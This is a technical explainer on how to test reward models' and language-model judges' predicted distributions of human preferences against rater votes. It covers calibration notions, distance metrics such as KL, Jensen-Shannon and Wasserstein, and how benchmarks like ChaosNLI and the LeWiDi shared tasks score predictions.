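# Testing predicted distributions of human judgment against held-out raters

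## Predicted distributions, rater votes and two meanings of calibration

A reward model is a machine learning model that scores a chatbot's answers roughly as human raters would, and developers use its scores to train language models. A language model judge does similar work when prompted with one or two answers and instructions for grading them. Both usually return a single verdict, such as "A is better" or a rating of 4 out of 5.

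Human raters often disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual votes in two datasets of paired answers. Raters clearly disagreed about the better answer on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, mostly because of differing tastes and vague prompts, not rater error. A model judge given a standard prompt picked a winner about as often on MultiPref pairs that divided raters (74%) as on pairs where they agreed (73%).

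Some reward models and judges therefore predict how a population of raters would split. To test such a prediction, a researcher has to compare it with real people's votes, which are usually few.

### One pair of answers and three distributions

One MultiPref prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. Answer A discusses style and other factors in 356 words, and answer B says in 53 words that it depends on personal preference. Suppose ten raters compare the two answers and seven prefer A. (These votes are invented; MultiPref has four per pair.) The pair of answers is an item, meaning one thing to judge, and the ten raters are its rater pool, of size n = 10. Each rater chooses between K = 2 options, A or B.

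The underlying rater distribution, p, gives the probability that a rater drawn at random from the population would choose each answer. Nobody observes p, and it depends on which population is meant. Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) warn in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* that a single distribution may represent none of the population's subgroups.

The vote proportions, p̂, are what the researcher has. If n_k raters gave answer k, then

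p̂_k = n_k / n,

so here p̂ = (0.7, 0.3). The usual assumption is that raters vote independently and that p is the same for all of them. Under it, a population with p_A = 0.7 produces exactly seven votes for A in 27% of pools of ten. But a population with p_A = 0.6 does so in 21% of pools, one with 0.8 in 20%, and an evenly divided one in 12%. Ten votes cannot tell these populations apart with any confidence.

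The predicted distribution, q, consists of the model's K probabilities for the item. A model that gives A a probability of 0.6 has q = (0.6, 0.4). Whether this prediction is wrong depends on p, not on p̂.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) takes a specified distribution of human votes as its target. It contrasts this with an older approach, which assumes that each item has one true label and that dissenting raters got it wrong. Under that approach, the three votes for B would be noise. Testing q only makes sense if the target is a distribution.

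The choice of metric matters because the common distances between distributions (KL divergence, Jensen-Shannon divergence and total variation distance) penalise different errors. A small rater pool also affects the result, since the votes of three to five people tend to look more unanimous than the population they came from.

### Where q comes from

For a judge, the simplest source is the set of scores, called logits, that the language model assigns to the possible next words. Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026), in *Human-Residual Steering*, take the logit z_k of each rating option and apply a softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

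q_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

A conventional reward model gives each answer one number, r. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the standard model of paired comparisons, two such numbers already imply a split:

q_A = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

A gap of 0.85 between the rewards gives q_A = 0.70. One number per answer cannot express that an answer is divisive, however. A distributional reward model outputs a distribution of scores or preferences instead. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) describes a version with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer, so that

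q_A = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With both σ equal to 1, a difference in means of 0.74 gives 0.70. Doubling both σ brings q_A down to 0.60 with the means unchanged.

Other designs don't use a bell curve. Zhang and colleagues also trained a classifier over the five points of a rating scale. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, draw repeated samples from a network that turns random noise into rewards. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train several reward functions and take q_A to be the weighted share that give A the higher reward.

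A researcher can also ask a language model to write out a probability, or run a judge many times and count its verdicts. Counting gives only coarse estimates of q_A, in steps of 0.1 for ten runs.

The method used to get a predicted distribution from a model can matter more than the choice of model. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, asked models to predict how demographic groups answer survey questions, and scored them by average total variation distance (lower is better). GPT-4 scored 0.229 when it stated the distribution, 0.278 when it wrote out a sequence of 30 sample answers, and 0.550 when the researchers read its next-word probabilities. Assigning equal probability to every option scored 0.363. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one fitted constant before the softmax, reduced the 0.550 score to 0.273,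 so overconfidence caused much of the error.

This ranking does not hold for every task. In *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), the small judge Gemma-2-9B had a slightly lower mean squared error when its probabilities came from its logits (0.116) than when it stated them without reasoning first (0.126). Reasoning first lowered the error of the stated probabilities to 0.107. The test is weak evidence about human raters because its votes came from another language model playing assorted personas. Still, any score measures a model together with the method used to extract q.

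### Entropy

Entropy condenses the spread of a distribution into one number:

H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log p_k,

where an answer with probability zero contributes nothing. Logarithms to base 2 give the result in bits and natural logarithms give it in nats. For the necklace votes,

H(p̂) = −0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 = 0.360 + 0.521 = 0.881 bits,

or 0.611 nats. Entropy is zero when all raters agree and reaches its maximum when they split evenly, which is 1 bit for two answers and 1.585 bits for three. So a seven-to-three vote, which looks like a fairly clear win, has 88% of the greatest possible entropy. A nine-to-one vote still has 0.469 bits.

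A model that predicts (0.3, 0.7) for the necklace pair matches the entropy of the votes exactly but reverses the preference, because entropy does not depend on which answer has the larger share.

### Calibration on average and calibration per item

Researchers use the word "calibration" for two different properties of q.

Average calibration is a property of groups of items. A model is calibrated on average if, across all the items where it gives A a probability of 70%, about 70% of the votes go to A, and the same holds at every other probability level. In symbols, the mean of p_A over the items with q_A = c equals c, for every c.

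Per-item calibration requires q = p on every item. In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue for this meaning wherever disagreement is genuine. Halpern and colleagues use a version that tolerates some error. Their "pairwise calibration" limits the mean squared gap between the model's share and the population's share over pairs of answers.

Per-item calibration implies average calibration. If q_A equals p_A for every item, then every item with q_A = 0.7 has p_A = 0.7, and so their average p_A is also 0.7. The reverse does not hold, because errors on different items can cancel. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) describes a calibrated classifier that assigns a cancer risk of 0.6 to a group of people. If everyone in one half of the group has cancer and only 20% of the other half do, the average is 0.6, but that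 estimate is wrong for both halves.

The same can happen with preferences. Suppose a model predicts q_A = 0.7 for a thousand pairs, of which half have p_A = 0.95 and half have p_A = 0.45. The model is perfectly calibrated on average, but it gives the same prediction for near-consensus and an almost even split, and on half the pairs it favours the less popular answer. A more extreme case is a model that ignores the item and always reports A's overall share of the votes. It is also calibrated on average, but its predictions don't distinguish between any of the items.

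For squared error the relation is exact. Let c be the mean of p_A among the items that receive the same q_A. Then

E[(q_A − p_A)²] = E[(q_A − c)²] + E[(c − p_A)²].

The first term on the right measures how far the model is from being calibrated on average. The second, which Perez-Lebel and colleagues call the grouping loss, measures the variation in p_A that the model's predictions don't capture. In the thousand pairs above, the first term is zero and the second is 0.25² = 0.0625, which corresponds to a typical error of 25 percentage points.

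With one vote per item, we can estimate the first term but not the second, unless we make further assumptions. Suppose a model predicts 0.7 for every pair. Raters might split 70/30 on each pair, or they might unanimously prefer A on 70% of pairs and B on the rest. With one vote per pair, we can't distinguish these cases, because 70% of the votes are for A in both. With two votes per pair we can, because the two raters agree on 58% of pairs in the first case (0.7² + 0.3²) and on all of them in the second. Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020), in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*, prove a general result of this kind for predictions of continuous quantities. When each input has one outcome, no finite dataset can verify that a non-random forecaster is calibrated on individual inputs. This is the basic reason a test of q needs several raters on the same item.

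Calibration is usually explained as meaning that an event given a 70% probability should happen 70% of the time. Baan, Fernández and colleagues point out that the "event" may be either a rater choosing A or the model's top answer being correct. Most calibration tests in machine learning use the second meaning, and they commonly treat the majority vote as the correct answer.

Measuring calibration against the majority vote is misleading on contested items. If raters split 70/30 in favour of A on every item, the majority always picks A, so a model that correctly predicts 0.7 is counted as right 100% of the time and looks badly underconfident. Baan, Aziz and colleagues showed this effect on language items with 100 votes each. When they scored the vote proportions as if they were a model's predictions, the expected calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy) was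 0.25. An ordinary trained classifier got 0.14, which is better by this measure.

Tuning a model to majority labels can worsen its calibration to the full distribution of annotators' labels. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, built an artificial dataset with one cluster of items on which annotators split 70/30. Temperature scaling fitted to majority labels reduced calibration error against those labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but increased it from 6.26% to 9.64% against labels drawn from the annotators' real distribution.

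### ChaosNLI

Few datasets have enough votes per item to estimate p precisely. At p_A = 0.7, the standard error of p̂_A is about 0.23 with MultiPref's four votes and 0.05 with 100. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduced the best-known dataset with enough votes, ChaosNLI, which has 100 new votes on each of 4,645 items. In its two main parts, raters read a short context and a statement, and decide whether the statement is definitely correct given the context (entailment), definitely incorrect (contradiction) or neither (neutral), so K = 3. Researchers who study judges use ChaosNLI even though it doesn't cover preferences between chatbot answers, and Lyu and colleagues include it among their 14 benchmarks.

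The main parts of Nie and colleagues' dataset hold 1,514 items from an older dataset, SNLI, and 1,599 from another, MNLI. Each item already had five votes, and Nie and colleagues took only those where the majority answer had three of the five. Scores on the main parts therefore reflect performance on contested items, not typical ones. Average entropy is 0.80 bits in the SNLI part, compared with 0.31 in a pilot on 100 SNLI items where the first five raters had all agreed. In a third part, αNLI, raters choose which of two hypotheses better explains a short story. Its 1,532 items are a complete development set, not selected for disagreement.

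When items are selected because their old five votes were divided, those votes are not a fair sample of p. For one SNLI item, raters judged whether a woman described as sitting on a bench wearing headphones is listening to music. Three of the first five raters said entailment, but of the 100 new raters, 93 said neutral and 7 said entailment. If the new shares are close to p, five raters would produce exactly three votes for entailment about 3 times in 1,000. A search through thousands of items for divided votes will turn up some such flukes, although different raters and instructions may also have contributed here. The majority answer changed on 25% of the selected SNLI items and 32% of the selected MNLI items.

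Nie and colleagues wanted to measure disagreement, so they checked rater quality with easy items on which more than 95% of an earlier group had given the same answer, rather than by agreement between raters. Raters had to get five of these right before starting, then pass a training round. About one in ten of the items they saw afterwards was a hidden check, and the researchers blocked anyone whose accuracy on the checks fell below 75%. In ChaosNLI, p therefore reflects the judgments of screened, attentive crowd workers. A separate group of raters gave 100 further votes on each of 200 items from each part, so the dataset can be used to measure how closely two large groups of raters match.

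## Distances between a predicted distribution and the votes on one item

In the necklace example, seven of ten raters preferred answer A, so p̂ = (0.7, 0.3). Suppose one model gives A a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.5. Both are off by 20 percentage points, but the first correctly predicts a majority for A and overstates its size, while the second predicts an even split. Which model scores better depends on the metric.

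The scores in this section are plug-in scores, which treat the vote proportions as if they were the underlying rater distribution. (Whether a metric stays proper with few votes is a question for the section on small rater pools.)

### Total variation distance and squared error

Total variation distance adds up the absolute differences and halves the sum:

TVD(p̂, q) = ½ Σ_k |p̂_k − q_k|.

Both models score ½ (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.20. With two answers, TVD is the error in A's share. With more answers, it is the share of votes that would have to change answers to turn one distribution into the other.

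Baan, Aziz and colleagues also interpret TVD as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of answers. So if TVD is 0.2 on a five-point scale, the model's probability for "4 or 5", or any other group of ratings, is off by at most 20 percentage points. They chose TVD partly because it is symmetric, lies between 0 and 1, and works when a distribution contains zeros. Their ordinary trained classifier had an average TVD of 0.26 on the SNLI part of ChaosNLI.

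Some papers leave out the ½ and call the result Manhattan distance, which is 0.40 for both models. Others square the differences. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) reports Manhattan distance alongside a "soft Brier score", the sum of squared differences, which is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 for both models. The paper describes this score as particularly sensitive to overconfident predictions, but squaring penalizes overconfidence no more than an equally large error in the other direction. It does penalize one large error more than several small ones with the same total.

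### Cross-entropy and KL divergence

Cross-entropy is the average log loss per vote:

CE(p̂, q) = −Σ_k p̂_k log q_k.

The first model's log loss is −ln 0.9 = 0.105 nats for each vote for A and −ln 0.1 = 2.303 nats for each vote for B. The average over seven votes for A and three for B is 0.765 nats. The second model's loss is 0.693 nats for every vote, so its average is lower.

Even a model that predicts (0.7, 0.3) has a cross-entropy of 0.611 nats, which is the entropy of the votes. KL divergence subtracts this unavoidable part:

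KL(p̂‖q) = Σ_k p̂_k log(p̂_k / q_k) = CE(p̂, q) − H(p̂).

The two models score 0.154 and 0.082 nats. Because H(p̂) does not depend on the model, cross-entropy and KL rank models in the same order on the same items. KL is easier to read, since zero means an exact match.

KL depends on the ratios between the actual and predicted probabilities. The first model underestimates the share of votes for B by a factor of three (0.1 instead of 0.3), while the second underestimates the share for A by a factor of only 1.4. For the same reason, a ten-point error produces a larger KL near the ends of the scale. Predicting 0.6 when the vote share is 0.5 gives a KL of 0.020 nats, but predicting 0.95 when it is 0.85 gives 0.070.

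Whether this is a fault depends on the use. If a developer wants to know how many people an answer will offend, predicting 5% when the true figure is 15% is a threefold error, and KL penalizes it heavily. If the developer only needs vote shares to within a few points, TVD is more suitable.

KL is not symmetric. The reversed form,

KL(q‖p̂) = Σ_k q_k log(q_k / p̂_k),

weights each answer by the model's probability instead of the raters' share. It mainly penalises a model for putting probability on answers that few raters chose. The two models now score 0.116 and 0.087 nats, so the second still wins, by less. A small change to the predictions reverses the order. With 0.88 and 0.48 in place of 0.9 and 0.5, KL(p̂‖q) favours the second model (0.099 against 0.115), while KL(q‖p̂) favours the first (0.091 against 0.105).

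The reversed form also has a practical problem, because it is infinite whenever the model gives any probability to an answer nobody chose. A softmax gives every answer some probability, so a unanimous vote produces an infinite score for almost any model. Unanimous votes are common in pools of three to five raters.

### Jensen-Shannon divergence

Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average, m = ½ (p̂ + q):

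JSD(p̂, q) = ½ KL(p̂‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m).

For the first model, m = (0.8, 0.2) and JSD is ½ (0.028 + 0.037) = 0.032 nats. For the second, m = (0.6, 0.4) and JSD is 0.021 nats. Swapping p̂ and q doesn't change JSD. JSD is always finite, because each probability in m is at least half the corresponding one in p̂ and in q, so no ratio in the formula exceeds 2. Its maximum is ln 2 = 0.693 nats, or 1 bit.

The table adds a third model, which is certain that every rater prefers A.

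| Metric | q = (0.9, 0.1) | q = (0.5, 0.5) | q = (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TVD | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Soft Brier score | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Cross-entropy (nats) | 0.765 | 0.693 | infinite |
| KL(p̂‖q) (nats) | 0.154 | 0.082 | infinite |
| KL(q‖p̂) (nats) | 0.116 | 0.087 | 0.357 |
| JSD (nats) | 0.032 | 0.021 | 0.117 |

Because JSD is bounded, it can hide the errors that KL penalises most. Nie and colleagues compared several language models with a "chance" baseline that gives every answer the same probability. On the αNLI part of ChaosNLI, BERT-base and the baseline both scored 0.321 on their Jensen-Shannon measure, but BERT-base scored 3.80 on KL, against 0.41 for the baseline. BERT-base probably gave tiny probabilities to answers that many raters chose, which KL penalises without limit.

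Which model was best also depended on the metric. On the SNLI part, BART had the lowest Jensen-Shannon score, while DistilBERT, a compressed model with the lowest accuracy of the group, had the lowest KL.

### When the model gives an answer zero probability

KL(p̂‖q) is infinite if q_k = 0 for an answer that even one rater chose. A single such item makes the average over a whole test set infinite. Zeros arise easily when a researcher runs a judge several times and counts its verdicts. For example, if all ten runs return A, then q = (1, 0). A model may also output a probability of 0%, or software may round a small probability down to zero.

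The usual remedy is clipping, which raises any probability below a small floor ε to ε. (The other probabilities then have to shrink slightly so that the total is still one.) For q = (1, 0) and the seven-to-three vote, the result is

KL ≈ 0.3 ln(1/ε) − 0.611.

The KL is 0.78 nats with a floor of 0.01, 3.53 with a floor of 10⁻⁶, and 7.68 with a floor of 10⁻¹². Each further tenfold reduction in the floor adds 0.69 nats, so the score depends mostly on a constant in the researcher's code. Items like this one can dominate a model's mean KL. If they make up 5% of the items, they add 0.18 nats to the mean with a floor of 10⁻⁶ and 0.38 with a floor of 10⁻¹². By comparison, a model that predicted 50% for the necklace pair scored only 0.08 nats on that item.

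Smoothing is an alternative. It mixes every prediction with equal probabilities for all K answers:

q′_k = (1 − λ) q_k + λ/K.

With λ = 0.02, (1, 0) becomes (0.99, 0.01), and KL is again 0.78. Unlike clipping, smoothing also changes predictions that contain no zeros. It turns (0.9, 0.1) into (0.892, 0.108) and lowers its KL from 0.154 to 0.137, so it also slightly improves an overconfident model's score on items where the model predicted no zeros.

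When q comes from counting verdicts over a few runs, a floor can reflect the uncertainty of so small a sample. Ten verdicts for A do not show that the chance of a verdict for B is one in a million. Adding one imaginary verdict for each answer gives q = (11/12, 1/12) and a KL of 0.20. Adding half a verdict for each gives a KL of 0.35, almost twice as large. Both choices are defensible, so a researcher should fix the rule before seeing any scores, apply it to every model and report it. TVD and JSD can be computed without such a rule.

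### Ordered ratings

None of these metrics accounts for the order of the answers, which matters for ratings but not for a choice between A and B.

Suppose three of ten people rate an answer 4 on a five-point scale and the other seven rate it 5. Two models correctly predict that 70% will rate it 5, but the first puts the remaining 30% on 3 and the second puts it on 1. Most people would call the second prediction worse. However, TVD is 0.30 for both, and JSD is 0.3 ln 2 = 0.208 nats for both. KL(p̂‖q) is infinite for both because neither model gives any probability to a 4.

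Wasserstein distance does separate the two models. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) explains it as the minimum "work" needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved multiplied by how far it moves. The first model's 30% has to move one step, from 3 to 4, which gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. The second model's 30% has to move three steps, which gives 0.3 × 3 = 0.9.

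With neighbouring ratings one unit apart, there is a simple formula. Let F(j) be the share of a distribution at rating j or below. Then

W(p̂, q) = Σ_{j=1}^{K−1} |F_p̂(j) − F_q(j)|.

For the second model, F_q is 0.3 at ratings 1 through 4, while F_p̂ is 0 at ratings 1 through 3 and 0.3 at rating 4. The differences add up to a Wasserstein distance of 0.9. When there are only two possible answers, the sum has one term and Wasserstein distance equals TVD.

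Wasserstein distance treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, but raters may not. It can also penalise poor predictions too little on divided items. If half the raters give a 1 and half give a 5, predictions of a unanimous 3 and a unanimous 5 both have a Wasserstein distance of 2, even though nobody gave a 3. TVD is 1.0 for the unanimous 3 and 0.5 for the unanimous 5. Reporting both metrics makes sense when testing whether a model predicts polarised opinion.

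### Why published scores often cannot be compared

Two papers can report different values of "JSD" for the same prediction and the same votes. Nie and colleagues use the abbreviation for Jensen-Shannon distance, which is the square root of the divergence. They prefer it because the square root is a metric in the mathematical sense: among other things, going from one distribution to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly. Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025), in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, use the divergence itself with logarithms to base 2, and subtract it from 1 so that higher scores are better. The two necklace predictions could appear in print in any of these forms:

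| What the paper reports | q = (0.9, 0.1) | q = (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence, nats | 0.032 | 0.021 |
| Divergence, bits | 0.047 | 0.030 |
| Square root, from nats | 0.180 | 0.145 |
| Square root, from bits | 0.216 | 0.174 |
| 1 − divergence, bits | 0.953 | 0.970 |

A reader who knows the log base can convert nats to bits by dividing by 0.693. Averages of square roots are harder to convert, because squaring one does not generally give the average divergence. The two averages can also rank models differently. Suppose one model has a divergence of 0.04 on each of two items, and another has 0 and 0.09. The first has the lower average divergence (0.040 against 0.045), but the second has the lower average square root (0.15 against 0.20).

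Papers do not always state the log base. Nie and colleagues write "log" for both entropy and KL, but their reported values imply that entropy is in bits and KL is in nats. For a baseline that gives three answers equal probability, KL equals log 3 − H(p̂). Average entropy in the SNLI part is 0.80. If both quantities were in bits, the baseline's KL would be 1.585 − 0.80 = 0.785. Converting the entropy to nats gives 1.099 − 0.554 = 0.545, which is close to the reported 0.546.

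The direction of KL also varies. Nie and colleagues put the human distribution first, but some authors put the model's first. The letters in the formula don't reliably show which distribution is which, since *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* uses q for the raters' distribution rather than the model's. The only safe course is to read the formula and, where the votes are available, recompute the scores from them.

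Scores from different datasets may not be comparable even when they are computed with the same formula. Cross-entropy cannot fall below the entropy of the votes, so even a perfect prediction has a higher cross-entropy on datasets where people disagree more. The maximum Wasserstein distance on a K-point scale is K − 1, or 4 on a five-point scale and 10 on an eleven-point scale.

### The metrics of the Learning with Disagreements shared tasks

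A shared task is a research competition in which teams submit predictions for the same test data. The Learning with Disagreements (LeWiDi) shared task has had three editions, all on datasets that keep every rater's answer, and its organisers have changed the metrics each time.

The 2021 edition used micro F1, a measure of accuracy, to test whether a system predicted the single accepted label, and cross-entropy to test its full predicted distribution. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues, 2023) describes the second edition, which covered hateful, offensive, sexist and abusive language. The organisers made cross-entropy the main metric and F1 only a secondary one, reasoning that a single true label can't be assumed in such subjective tasks. The results support the change, since on items where raters were most evenly divided, the single labels from the 14 best submissions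 were wrong 46% of the time, little better than chance.

The 2023 organisers warned that cross-entropy scores on different datasets are not comparable, since much of the difference comes from the entropy of the votes. The best score was 0.185 on ConvAbuse, where raters were unanimous on 86% of items, and 0.472 on MD-Agreement, where they were unanimous on 42%.

The competition's baseline always predicted the most frequent class. If that means a probability of one, its cross-entropy should be infinite if even one rater votes for the other class. Yet the baseline has finite scores, from 2.7 on one dataset to 8.9 on ArMIS, a set of Arabic tweets, which implies that the scoring replaced zero probabilities with a small positive value. The best systems on ArMIS scored 0.469. Five of the 23 submitted systems did worse than 0.693, the cross-entropy in nats of predicting 50% every time, and one scored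 11.6, worse than the baseline. Such large scores show that a system was confidently wrong on some items, but their exact size is not very informative.

The organisers dropped both F1 and cross-entropy for the third edition. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) cites Rizzi and colleagues, who found that cross-entropy has several counterintuitive properties and that Manhattan and Euclidean distances suit two-way choices better. Rizzi and colleagues also warned that the metrics they examined have limits with more than two classes.

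The 2025 edition used Manhattan distance for a dataset of yes-or-no judgments about irony. For an inference dataset in which raters could choose several labels at once, the organisers computed the distance separately for each label and took the average. They chose Wasserstein distance for two datasets with ordered ratings, one of sarcasm from 1 to 6 and one of paraphrases from −5 to 5, so that a near miss would add less to the distance than a far one.

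They judged the new metrics intuitive and robust, but noted that the maximum Wasserstein distance depends on the dataset. The winning system, Opt-ICL, scored 0.746 on sarcasm and 1.200 on paraphrases, where the largest possible distances are 5 and 10. Dividing by these maximums gives 0.149 and 0.120, so the paraphrase distance is larger in raw terms but smaller relative to its scale. Rescaling removes only the effect of scale length, so one dataset may still be harder to predict than the other.

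Competitors adapt their systems to the metric. The PromotionGo team trained its irony system to minimise absolute differences because the organisers scored entries by Manhattan distance. It tied for first place on the irony dataset with a distance of 0.428 (a TVD of 0.214). A baseline that gave every item the most frequent distribution in the training data scored 0.518.

### Which metrics agree with expert judgment

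The arguments for these metrics are mostly mathematical. Kurniawan and colleagues tested several of them against people's opinions of the predictions themselves.

They also proposed a metric they call soft accuracy, which adds up the smaller of the two probabilities for each answer:

Σ_k min(p̂_k, q_k) = 1 − TVD(p̂, q).

For both necklace models it is 0.80, the sum of at most 0.7 for A and at most 0.3 for B. They describe this as the proportion of the judgment distribution that the model predicted correctly. It equals ordinary accuracy when the raters are unanimous and the model is certain.

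Kurniawan and colleagues proved that soft accuracy never exceeds 1 − JSD when JSD is measured in bits, or equivalently, that JSD never exceeds TVD. In their example, the vote is evenly divided and the prediction is (0.2, 0.8). Soft accuracy is 0.70, but 1 − JSD is 0.93, which looks close to perfect even though the prediction is off by 30 percentage points.

For the comparison with human judgment, the researchers used a private collection of legal problems described by people who had asked an Australian charity for help. Practising lawyers had labelled each description with one or more of 33 areas of law, such as neighbourhood disputes. The researchers trained two language models, RoBERTa and an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3, in 13 ways each.

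Eighteen lawyers then read texts, chose the relevant areas of law for each one themselves, and saw predictions from two training methods side by side. They picked the more accurate prediction or answered "both" or "neither". From about 1,200 comparisons on 445 texts, the researchers calculated a score for each training method, which was higher if the method won often or beat strong opponents. They then measured how closely each metric's scores for the 13 methods followed the scores calculated from the lawyers' choices.

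Because a text could belong to several areas of law, the probabilities did not have to sum to one. The study therefore used soft micro F1, a general version of soft accuracy, and averaged JSD over the areas of law. The table shows the correlations (Pearson's r), with an asterisk on those statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Metric | RoBERTa | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| Soft micro F1 | 0.804* | 0.343 |
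| Micro F1 | 0.787* | 0.002 |
| Macro F1 | 0.774* | 0.087 |
| Soft macro F1 | 0.753* | 0.213 |
| 1 − JSD | 0.674* | 0.539 |
| Entropy correlation | 0.339 | 0.125 |

Macro F1 gives each area of law equal weight, however common it is. Kurniawan and colleagues conclude that 1 − JSD and soft micro F1 are among the best metrics for such data. They recommend reporting both, and relying on soft micro F1 when the audience needs an easily interpreted score.

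The evidence for this ranking is weak. With 13 methods as data points, a correlation of 0.804 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.45 to 0.94, so the RoBERTa results cannot distinguish between the top five metrics. No metric reached significance for LLaMA. For RoBERTa, ordinary micro F1 did almost as well as its soft version, even though it only checks whether each predicted probability falls on the same side of 50% as the lawyers' share.

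The lawyers' task may partly explain that last result. They judged which prediction was more accurate given their own reading of the problem, not which better matched how their colleagues' answers would split. A lawyer can quickly recognise a wrong area of law, but has no obvious way to tell whether 60% or 80% of other lawyers would choose the right area.

Kurniawan and colleagues also left out KL and cross-entropy because they expected both to correlate strongly with metrics already included. That correlation may not hold for models that make very confident errors. In Nie and colleagues' results, BERT-base matched the chance baseline on Jensen-Shannon distance but had nine times the baseline's KL.

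## Agreement with vote proportions across many items

Researchers usually score a test set by averaging a distance such as TVD or KL divergence over its items. The average does not show why a model did badly. The model may be overconfident on every item, which is easy to correct afterwards, or it may give the same prediction for divisive items and clear ones, which is hard to correct. Squared error can be divided into parts that separate these faults.

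### Squared error, with votes or with vote shares

For a choice between A and B, let q_i be the predicted probability of A on item i, and p̂_i the share of votes for A. The mean squared error over N items is

MSE = (1/N) Σ_i (q_i − p̂_i)².

The soft Brier score adds up the squared errors for all answers, so with two answers it is twice the MSE.

The original Brier score compares predictions with single outcomes. Applied to votes, it is the average of (q_i − y)², where y is 1 for a vote for A and 0 for a vote for B. On one item this average equals

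(q_i − p̂_i)² + p̂_i (1 − p̂_i).

The extra term measures the raters' disagreement and is the same for every model. For the necklace pair and a prediction of 0.9, the squared error is 0.04 and the extra term is 0.21. Papers use the name "Brier score" for both versions, so a score of 0.25 can come from a good prediction on a divisive item or a poor prediction on a clear one.

### Reliability diagrams and binned calibration error

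To draw a reliability diagram against vote shares, a researcher sorts the items into bins by their predicted probability of A. Each bin becomes one point, with the mean prediction on the horizontal axis and the mean vote share for A on the vertical axis. If a model is calibrated on average, its points lie on the diagonal, apart from random variation.

Suppose a model makes only three different predictions for 100 pairs of answers:

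| Prediction for A | Items | Vote shares for A | Mean vote share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 0.9 on half, 0.7 on half | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 0.9 on half, 0.3 on half | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 0.5 on half, 0.1 on half | 0.3 |

The points are (0.9, 0.8), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.3). The model is too extreme at both ends, and its middle point is on the diagonal.

The binned calibration error is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of items n_j in each bin j:

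Σ_j (n_j/N) |q̄_j − p̄_j|,

where q̄_j is the mean prediction in the bin and p̄_j the mean vote share. Here it is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.06. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, computes this error separately for each possible answer and averages the results.

The choice of bins affects the result. In a wide bin, overestimates and underestimates can cancel out. Narrow bins contain few items, so chance moves their points off the diagonal even if the model is perfect.

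### Calibration, resolution and a fixed term

If all the predictions in a bin are identical, the squared error splits exactly:

MSE = calibration − resolution + fixed term,

where, with p̄ as the mean vote share over all items,

calibration = Σ_j (n_j/N) (q̄_j − p̄_j)²,

resolution = Σ_j (n_j/N) (p̄_j − p̄)²,

fixed term = (1/N) Σ_i (p̂_i − p̄)².

The calibration term is the squared distance from the diagonal, so lower is better. Resolution measures how far the bins differ from one another in their actual votes, so higher is better. The fixed term is the variance of the vote shares and does not depend on the model. (When predictions vary within a bin, a small remainder is left over.)

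In the example, p̄ is 0.62 and the three terms are 0.006, 0.034 and 0.082, which gives an MSE of 0.054. Perfect recalibration would replace 0.9 with 0.8 and 0.2 with 0.3, but would reduce the MSE only to 0.048. Two-thirds of the total error comes from the middle bin, where every prediction is wrong by 30 percentage points. A reliability diagram does not show this error because the bin's mean is right.

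A model that always predicts p̄ has zero calibration error and zero resolution, so its MSE equals the fixed term, which makes that term a natural benchmark. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) calls a forecast useful if it scores below this benchmark, which happens when its resolution exceeds its calibration error. The paper traces the decomposition to Murphy's 1973 work on forecasts of single events. Kohli extends it to vote shares.

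With single events, or one vote per item, the fixed term is p̄(1 − p̄). This is larger than the variance of the vote shares because it also includes the disagreement among raters of the same item.

High resolution doesn't prove that a model can tell which items divide people. Suppose a model predicts 0.8 for half the items and 0.2 for the rest, and the mean vote share in each half matches the prediction. The model is equally uncertain about every item, but its resolution is 0.3² = 0.09. Kohli suggests that a model with the same uncertainty on every item has a resolution near zero, which is true only if the model also favours the same answer on every item.

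*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) derives this split for every proper score, not just squared error. For log loss, KL divergences replace the squared differences.

### What goes wrong with the majority vote

In most machine learning papers, the horizontal axis of a reliability diagram shows the model's confidence in its top answer, and the vertical axis shows how often that answer matches the majority vote. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance of the points from the diagonal.

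In the test by Baan, Aziz and colleagues, an oracle that reported the exact vote proportions had a worse expected calibration error (ECE) than an ordinary classifier (0.25 against 0.14). The oracle's ECE is the average gap between the majority's share of the vote and 100%, so 0.25 means that the average majority was 75%. The oracle's score could improve only if it reported more agreement than the raters showed.

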